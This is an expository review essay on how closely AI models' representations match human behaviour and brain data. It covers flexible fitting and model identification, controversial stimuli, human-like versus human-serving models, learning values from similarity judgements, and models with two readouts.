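Suppose two networks each describe a picture with two numbers. One number is positive for red things and negative for yellow things, and the other is positive for food and negative for vehicles. Network A gives more weight to colour, and network B gives more weight to category.

| Picture | Network A (colour, kind) | Network B (colour, kind) |
|---|---|---|
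| Strawberry | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Fire engine | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Banana | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Yellow taxi | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |

Suppose also that people group these objects by kind, so when shown the strawberry, the banana and the fire engine, they pick the fire engine as the odd one out. If we measure similarity by the inner product, network A's similarity is 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8 for strawberry and fire engine, −8 for strawberry and banana, and −10 for banana and fire engine. Network A therefore pairs the two red things, which makes the banana the odd one out. The four pictures form four triplets, and network A gets all of them wrong while network B gets them all right.

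Now a researcher fits one weight to each number. Dividing network A's colour numbers by 3 and multiplying its kind numbers by 3 makes its representation identical to network B's, so both networks score 100%. The fitted score shows that network A had the information people use, since no weights could have produced that score from a network that didn't distinguish food from vehicles. But it hides the fact that only network B arranged the pictures as people do before the fitting, and fitting a full table of weights hides even more.

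Brain data show a similar pattern. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, found that networks with different designs predicted activity in visual areas of the brain about equally well once trained and fitted.

### Can the best score pick out the right model?

Nobody knows exactly how people represent pictures, so an ordinary experiment can't show whether the best-fitting model is the right one. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan used neural networks whose representations they knew in place of human participants.

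Researchers fitted a full table of weights for each of 20 vision models, using 4.5 million odd-one-out judgements from THINGS. They then adjusted how random each model's choices were, so that its answers varied as much as those of different people judging the same triplet. One model at a time answered new triplets in place of the human participants. The researchers then went back to the original representations of all 20 models, including the one that had produced the answers, and fitted them to these artificial answers. They tested whether the model that had produced the answers would best predict the answers about new images.

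A model picked at random would be the source 5% of the time. With a few thousand judgements, the model with the best score was the source less than 20% of the time. This rate stayed below 50% at 100,000 judgements and below 80% even at 4.2 million. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, most of them trained on images and text, the rate levelled off at about 70%.

An easier question was whether the winner at least belonged to the same broad type as the source. With 4.2 million judgements, the winner had the same kind of training objective about 74% of the time and the same kind of architecture (convolutional network or Vision Transformer) about 70% of the time. The architecture result is weak, because a model picked at random would match the source's architecture at least half the time.

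*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) used the responses of known networks in place of brain recordings. Common comparison methods did not reliably identify the right network, and their success depended partly on the choice of images. The responses contained no noise, so identification would be harder with real recordings.

### Why the wrong model won

The errors were systematic. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 often won on data that other models produced, while some models regularly lost on their own data. The table shows two models that predicted people well and three that often lost on their own data. "Change" is 1 minus the correlation between the distances among the images before fitting to people and the same distances afterwards.

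| Model | Zero-shot match with people | Fitted match | Change | Effective dimensions after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 59.6% | 0.17 | 16 |
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 59.3% | 0.21 | 50 |
| NASNet-L | 38.0% | 51.1% | 0.52 | 118 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 40.9% | 52.5% | 0.55 | 218 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 50.7% | 0.62 | 53 |

The zero-shot score for NASNet-L is much lower than the one Muttenthaler and colleagues reported, probably because Avitan and Golan always used the layer before the category scores, instead of whichever layer matched people better.

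The number of effective dimensions measures how many directions account for most of the variation among the images:

effective dimensions = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. If the images vary equally along 16 directions and not at all along the others, the result is 16.

In a regression across all pairs of models, a source was more likely to lose if fitting it to people had changed its representation a lot or had left it with many effective dimensions. It was also more likely to lose to rivals that needed only a small change. A likely reason is that EfficientNet-B7 has to change a lot to give human-like answers, and it has to learn that change again from the artificial data. CLIP starts closer to the target, so it can learn nearly the same answers with less adjustment.

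Models with more dimensions in their representations also have more weights to fit, but this did not explain the errors. When the researchers reduced every model to its 500 main directions of variation, the source model fit best no more often than before.

### Accuracy against identification

A less flexible readout found the source more often but predicted people less well. Averaged over the 20 models, the match with real human choices was 43% without fitting, 49% with one weight for each number and 55% with the full table. Fitting also made the models harder to tell apart, as the gap between the best and worst model was 17 percentage points without fitting and 9 with the full table.

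This limits what we can conclude from some of the earlier results. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that ten image-text models and ViT-G/14 all scored about 60% to 61% after fitting, and differences that small are little evidence of which model represents objects most like people do. The problem is smaller for the reading-time studies, because a regression can change how strongly surprisal affects the predicted reading time but can't rearrange a whole representation.

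The simulations may also overestimate how often studies of people would identify the right model, because the true source was always among the 20 candidates, whereas no existing network is likely to represent pictures exactly as people do. But the recovery rates apply to this set of models and this task, and a comparison of a few very different models might recover the source more often.

### Equal performance, different representations

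Some of the argument for convergence assumes that networks that do a task well must represent it in similar ways. A simple network shows why they need not. Suppose it multiplies an input x by a table of weights W₁ to get its internal representation, then multiplies that by W₂ to get its output. For any table M that has an inverse,

W₂W₁x = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x

The two sides give the same output for every input, but the internal representation is W₁x on the left and MW₁x on the right. Training may favour some of these solutions over others, so the question is how similar the representations of trained networks are.

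Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, worked this out for pairs of such networks trained on separate, noisy samples of the same problem. Under some simplifying assumptions, the correlation between their representations is

ρ = SNR / [SNR + 1/(α − 1)] if α > 1

ρ = α × SNR / [SNR + 1/(1 − α)] if α < 1

SNR is the strength of the pattern to be learned divided by the strength of the noise, and α is the number of training examples divided by the number of values in each input. The table gives some results.

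| Examples per input value (α) | Correlation when SNR is 1 | Correlation when SNR is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Better generalisation doesn't always come with more similar representations. When α is above 1, networks trained at either SNR make equally large errors on new data, but their representations are much more similar to one another when the SNR is higher. When α is far below 1, the networks trained at the higher SNR make larger errors, but their representations are still more similar.

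These comparisons depend on measuring error in absolute terms. If the pattern is stronger and the noise stays the same, the same error is a smaller share of what there was to learn. Another of the study's results avoids this problem because Umar and Laio trained two kinds of network on the same data, one purely linear and one with a nonlinear step. The linear network nearly always made smaller errors, but its representation was less informative. Knowing which items were close together in the nonlinear network revealed more about the linear network than the reverse.

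Performance and similarity were still related, however. The networks made the largest errors and had the least similar representations at about the same amount of training data, and networks trained to classify real photographs showed the same pattern. The study compares networks only with each other, so it doesn't directly test whether better models predict people better. It does make good performance weaker evidence of a shared representation.

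### Brain-like parts that do little of the work

A network may not rely on the parts of it that resemble human brain activity. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested this in 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. An attention head is a component that collects information from earlier words, and Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 of them.

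The task was to complete a pattern such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. People had done it with icons while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. For each attention head, the researchers measured how closely the differences between its responses to the eight patterns matched the differences in people's frontal brain activity. To measure how much the head contributed to the right answer, they copied its output from an intact prompt into a scrambled one and checked how much the probability of that answer rose.

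These two scores had an average correlation of only 0.017. The researchers then switched off heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off the same number at random. Removing the heads that contributed most lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal did. For the most brain-like heads, the extra loss peaked at 12.8 points, after about twice as many heads had been removed. As expected, the heads chosen for their effect on the answer mattered most, but brain-like heads still mattered more than random ones in 15 of the 17 models.

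One group of heads paid most attention to the symbol that appeared only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, their attention correlated with how people's gaze shifted between patterns, at 0.37 on average. Yet removing these heads did less damage, on average, than removing random heads. In five of the eight patterns that symbol was also the answer, so it is unclear whether people looked at it because it was rare or because it was the answer.

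Pinier and colleagues used one measure of brain activity and only eight patterns. The remaining heads may also have compensated for the ones they removed. They didn't test whether brain-like heads help predict people's answers, and a head that adds little to a model's accuracy could still carry information about people's mistakes.

### Making the models disagree

One remedy for the identification problem is to make the fit less flexible. In Avitan and Golan's data, a table of weights with only 30 columns matched people as well as the full table did, at about 56% on average, so some of the usual flexibility doesn't improve accuracy. Avitan and Golan also suggest forbidding negative values so that features can't cancel each other out.

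Another remedy is to choose pictures that distinguish between models. Most studies use random samples, on which many models give the same answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed creating images on which two models disagree. If one classifier labels an image a lion and the other a race car, a person's answer must count against at least one of them.

The method can distinguish between models that otherwise look equally good. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, 864 people ranked pairs of faces by similarity. The study compared six networks with the same architecture but different training, without fitting any weights to the human data. On random pairs of computer-generated faces seen from the front, no network did significantly better than another. On pairs chosen to make the networks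 disagree, two did clearly worse than the other four.

Which network did best still depended on the kind of face. A network trained to work out the shape, texture, pose and lighting that produced an image was among the best on computer-generated faces, while one trained to identify people from photographs did best on realistic faces. Well-chosen pictures can reveal differences between networks that random samples miss, but one set may not be enough to show which network is most human-like.

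In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied the method to classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of these classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two classifiers' labels for each picture.

The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched 48.6% to 51.3% of people's choices. Their average had to be about 50%, because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers in a pair, but a single classifier could have scored much higher, and none did. In simulations where one classifier's predictions determined the choices, that classifier matched about 86% to 88% of them. The majority vote of other people predicted the real choices about as well, so the pictures were not simply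 too confusing to judge.

This arithmetic does not apply to seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. How well the classifiers matched people was not significantly related to their size, ordinary accuracy or resistance to misleading changes. However, scores on such pictures are lower than they would be on ordinary photographs. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* that these scores are better for comparing models than for judging how human-like a model is overall.

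### Testing under new conditions

Testing a model under new conditions can also reveal that it works differently from the system it predicts. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, showed this with a simulated zebrafish whose neural circuit they knew completely. An automated search produced models that predicted the fish's neural activity very accurately under familiar kinds of visual motion. These models failed on a new kind of motion, and the connections they had learned were wrong. When the researchers gave the search information about which neurons were connected, it found models that also predicted activity under the new motion and recovered the circuit much more accurately.

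Psychologists have no such wiring diagram for similarity judgements or choices, but they can test a fitted model on a different task. For example, gLocal's better match to odd-one-out choices did not consistently extend to Demircan and colleagues' learning tasks. Such tests may be too rare. Bowers and colleagues, quoted in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), blame peer review, because reviewers and editors often want a model that resembles people rather than evidence that existing models don't.

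### Prediction without a known mechanism

For some purposes, it matters little whether a model represents things as people do. Avitan and Golan give the example of a brain-computer interface, which needs accurate predictions however they are produced. A chess site that wants an opponent who plays like a beginner can use Maia without knowing whether it represents the board as beginners do. The risk is in using a model outside the conditions in which it has proved accurate, as when Centaur recalled 256 digits.

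Chirimuuta, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that predictive accuracy trades off against understanding, so the most accurate model may not be the one that helps scientists most. But an accurate model can also help them improve a simpler one. Oh and Gobet describe a network trained on 82.8 million moves from the game 4-in-a-row. It correctly predicted moves that a standard theory of how people plan had got wrong, which exposed systematic failures in the theory that were not visible in the raw data. Another network, trained on about 13,000 choices between risky options, captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed, including a dependence on context. Both networks predicted well enough to show that the theories had left something out, and they did not have to represent the problem as people do to achieve this.

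## Should aligned representations match people or only serve them?

How closely a representation should match people's depends on its purpose, and so does whether the model should reproduce human errors or avoid them. A scientist studying how people read X-rays needs a model that misses the tumours people miss, and for the same reasons, while a hospital needs a model that finds those tumours.

| Purpose | What has to match people | Human errors |
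|---|---|---|
| Explaining human minds | Responses, representations and the steps that connect them | Reproduce them, for the same reasons |
| Standing in for participants in studies | How often people give each response | Reproduce them, as often as people make them |
| Communicating with people | Concepts, and what people take words to mean | Predict them, but avoid making them |
| Generalising as people expect | Which new cases count as similar to familiar ones | Avoid them |
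| Learning what people value | Concepts, and how choices relate to what people want | Predict them, and avoid mistaking them for preferences |

A model has to match people most closely when its purpose is to explain how minds work. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) requires such a model to perform like people and to have internal representations and computations that mirror theirs. A model that stands in for study participants only has to give the same responses as people at the same rates. If 30% of patients misread a medicine label, 30% of simulated patients should misread it too. But a program that explains the label to patients should predict the misreading and choose words that prevent it.

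Someone who tells a household robot to keep the cat out of the tumble dryer expects it to keep the dog out too. To do that, the robot has to group cats with dogs, as people do, but it doesn't have to copy their lapses of attention.

Learning values requires shared concepts too. Suppose a shopper walks past the oat milk because they don't know it can replace ordinary milk. A machine that assumes they know this will conclude that they dislike oat milk. Rane and colleagues showed formally that ignoring such differences in concepts leads to systematic mistakes about what people value, and they propose inferring a person's concepts and values together.

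### Models built for vision science

Linsley and colleagues argue that vision science should build its own models instead of waiting for better ones from the AI industry. Their best argument is that current engineering gives researchers little to build on, because none of the design or training features they examined explained which of the more accurate networks better predicted the activity of monkey neurons.

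They propose training networks on something closer to an infant's experience, such as computer-generated scenes in which objects move and the viewpoint changes, and developing new training objectives suited to them. It is an open question whether some features of brains, such as noisy neurons, would emerge from this training or whether researchers would have to build them in.

The main objection to this programme is that it has yet to produce better models. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that earlier, smaller attempts had mixed results, and mainstream AI models still predict some human behaviour best, as CLIP did in the learning tasks. The case for a separate path is therefore stronger for neurons and for the image regions that networks rely on, where Linsley and colleagues found a decline, than for behaviour in general.

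### Assistants and models of people

Binz and colleagues want developers to find post-training methods that preserve a base model's fit to human behaviour, including its randomness and the differences between individuals. Simulated patients could help train psychiatrists, simulated students could help teachers design courses, and simulated populations could show how people might respond to a policy before a government adopts it. Binz and colleagues cite Centaur as evidence that post-training can also improve the fit.

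But Centaur wasn't trained to be an assistant, so its success doesn't show that one model can both predict people and answer users' questions well. The goals conflict directly if a model answers by drawing from the same probabilities it uses to predict people. If 40% of people get a question wrong and the model reproduces that rate, it will answer users wrongly 40% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues treat a model *of* people and a model *for* people as different products. Post-training favours behaviour that people approve of, so a researcher who uses an assistant to simulate voters or shoppers may get idealised behaviour. The researcher may not notice this if the simulation looks right wherever people follow the norms. Shapira and colleagues recommend base models for predicting long interactions and post-trained models for one-off choices.

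This division is less clear in practice, because a product that serves people often has to model their behaviour. An assistant helping someone sell a house has to recognise when a buyer is bluffing, and a tutor has to predict a student's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that one system could do both, since they think post-trained models keep their knowledge of how people behave.

### Should developers train language models to be human-like?

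The Psych-201 results prompted *Should we train LLMs to be human?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The post connects the results to a study of how language models answer psychological questionnaires. The models differed most in how much they attributed experiences to themselves, including inner speech, vivid imagination and neurotic feelings. Newer models tended to do this less, but a few high-end models accounted for most of the trend. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were at opposite ends of the scale, although they probably share a base model.

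The argument for making models less human-like is that some human traits make an assistant worse. For example, few users want an assistant that becomes distressed halfway through a task. But a model that loses these traits may also lose some of its ability to understand what people want. The post leaves open whether a model that doesn't behave like people is also worse at predicting their behaviour.

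The evidence suggests that matching people and serving them don't always occur together. A questionnaire measures how a model describes itself, while Psych-201 measures how well it predicts human behaviour. Post-training reduced performance on Psych-201 only slightly on average, and it often improved predictions of survey answers.

The website If Anyone Builds It makes a similar distinction in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, using the example of an actress whose job is to predict what a drunk person would say. Getting drunk would make her predictions worse, so training her to predict better would not make her drunk. By the same reasoning, a language model could predict anxious people without being anxious, or kind people without being kind. The analogy shows that a predictor need not resemble what it predicts, but a network might still predict people partly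 through processes like theirs.

In *Let LLMs be LLMs*, Dahlgren suggests that people could learn to use chatbots that are less human-like and less likeable. Users would then have more freedom to choose a model for its abilities, but they would have to do more to avoid misunderstandings.

### When being different helps

In *Beneficial Misalignment*, an essay on the blog of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, Cheung (2026) argues that resemblance to people is a useful sign of competence only up to human level, and that a system forced to process information as people do could never outperform them. Cheung's example is move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A person had about a one in 10,000 chance of playing that move, and AlphaGo won the game. Cheung would judge AI by results such as inventions and cures, but accepts that a model meant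 to explain the brain should resemble it.

The main objection is that most moves a strong player would almost never make are bad. AlphaGo could distinguish brilliant moves from blunders because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. A clinical trial can similarly test whether a new drug works. Unfamiliar advice about raising a child or reforming a law is much harder to check, because the results may take decades and people may disagree about what counts as success.

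The claim that matching people limits a system to human-level performance is also too broad. A system can share people's concepts and still outperform them, as long as it doesn't reproduce every human error. AligNet, for instance, improved both performance and the fit to human behaviour in most cases.

### Do human-like representations help a system learn values?

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". For each of ten values, including morality, honesty and fairness, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were.

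A simple learning program, or agent, then had to find actions that people rated highly. On each of 1,000 turns, it chose from ten actions and received the average human rating of its choice, plus a little noise. It learned from 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

The agent predicted ratings from similarities, which stayed fixed while it learned:

predicted ratings = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

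Here y lists the ratings the agent has seen, K contains the similarities among the familiar actions, and K* contains their similarities to the new ones. Suppose the agent has learned that stealing a quarter rates 5 and paying for a coffee rates 80, and that the two actions have a similarity of 0 to each other and 1 to themselves. The new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver. If its similarity is 0.8 to stealing and 0.2 to paying for coffee, the predicted rating is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 80 = 20. A language model whose similarities depended mainly on the word "pay" might reverse these two values, making the prediction 65.

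Wynn and colleagues measured how closely similarities from each of 20 language models matched people's. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so none of the models matched people very closely. The next table shows how the closeness of this match correlated with the agent's results for six of the ten values. A bad choice is one that people rated below 50.

| Value | Average rating while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average rating on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
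|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More human-like similarities helped most with new actions. The exception was an action's difficulty, which may vary too much from person to person for people to agree on it. The evidence on safety during learning is weaker. For four of the ten values, agents with more human-like similarities made more bad choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these choices were rated just below 50, and that the same agents made far fewer very bad ones.

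The agent also performed better when each language model's similarities were gradually moved towards people's. With people's own similarities, it made about 38 bad choices in 1,000 while learning morality, compared with 594 when the similarities reflected only the length of the descriptions. But the length-based similarities worked better during learning when the reward was the length of the description, so human-like representations aren't the best for every task.

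The setting is much simpler than real life, however. The study combined 100 runs for each language model but had only 20 different sets of similarities, so the evidence is weaker than the very small published p-values suggest. All the raters were English speakers in the United States, and averaging their ratings hid their disagreements. Most importantly, the agent's only goal was to earn high human ratings. The experiment therefore tests whether a system can learn what people value, but not whether it would act on those values if it had other goals.

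The effect also nearly disappeared with chat models. When nine of them chose actions directly from written lists, most averaged less than one immoral choice per run, and how closely they matched human similarity judgments correlated at only 0.10 with the average rating. These models had been trained extensively on human preferences, so the task was probably too easy to show much difference.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic case. The researchers trained language models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models, and measured how the training changed adherence to 66 values. How far training on one value spread to another had a correlation of 0.45 with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two values, but only 0.05 with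 the similarity between their written descriptions. Internal representations therefore seem to matter for how values generalise. But the researchers compared a model's representations with one another and not with people's, so the study doesn't show that more human-like representations would generalise better.

### One representation with two readouts

A single representation could serve both purposes if it had two readouts, one that predicts what people will do and one that gives the best answer. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. One readout would estimate how many people will say 10 cents, and the other would answer 5 cents. A tutor could use both to decide what to explain.

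This would remove the conflict between imitating human mistakes and giving users correct answers, provided the representation contains the information both readouts need. Training on human judgements can destroy some of that information, as the naive transformation of CLIP did.

The strongest evidence that two readouts can work comes from chess. Retraining only Maia-2's output layer let it find the best move in most positions where it had predicted a blunder. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) instead adapted a network trained for strong play to predict human moves. They froze a Leela network and added a trainable branch that takes in a written description of the game, including the players' ratings. In a set of fast games, the frozen network alone matched 41% of human moves and the network with the branch matched 55%, compared with 52% for Maia-2.

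Because the original weights stayed fixed, removing the branch would restore the strong player exactly. But the branch changes the numbers passed between the network's layers instead of only reading them, so the two uses don't share exactly the same representation. The branch also uses a language model already trained on chess, which may supply some of its knowledge of human play. Siu and Istead found that the combined program drifted back towards strong play at ratings far below those in its training data. Their later tests suggested that retraining the whole network could improve its predictions of human moves.

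Language models also offer some evidence. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), simple classifiers could decode both what an all-knowing observer would believe about a story and what its main character believed from the same internal activations. Accuracy varied between models and tasks, and the activations generally represented the observer's beliefs more clearly.

It is less certain that a new readout can find correct answers that a model doesn't already give. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) describes a model that identified the musician Sting as a police officer, while a classifier trained on its internal representations gave the right answer. Such classifiers were more accurate on average than the models' own answers, but most disagreements arose when either the classifier or the model was uncertain. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes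 that they mostly do not.

A fair test would fit both readouts to one fixed representation and compare them with two separately trained models on both familiar and new tasks. Even if the shared representation did equally well, scientists who want to explain how people think would still need other evidence.

### What counts as the best answer?

In chess, a strong engine can supply the best move. Values have no such answer key, and people's choices don't fully reveal what they want. A common model of choice shows why:

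p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are how much a person values options A and B, and β is how reliably they choose the one they value more. Suppose someone takes a certain $4 over a 50% chance of $10 73% of the time. The model fits this if they value the certain $4 more by 2 units and β is 0.5. It fits equally well if they value the gamble more by 2 units and β is −0.5, which would mean they tend to choose what they value less.

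The choices alone can't rule out the second explanation, even though it sounds absurd. A more realistic case is someone who avoids a gamble, either because they dislike risk or because they overestimate the chance of losing. An adviser should respect the dislike but correct the mistaken estimate. The readout that predicts people could do so perfectly without showing which explanation is right, but someone has to decide between them before the readout that gives the best answer can be trained.

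Researchers could ask people what they would choose with more time or better information. That would help separate mistakes from preferences. But people may still disagree after thinking it over, and their answers may depend on how researchers explain the options.
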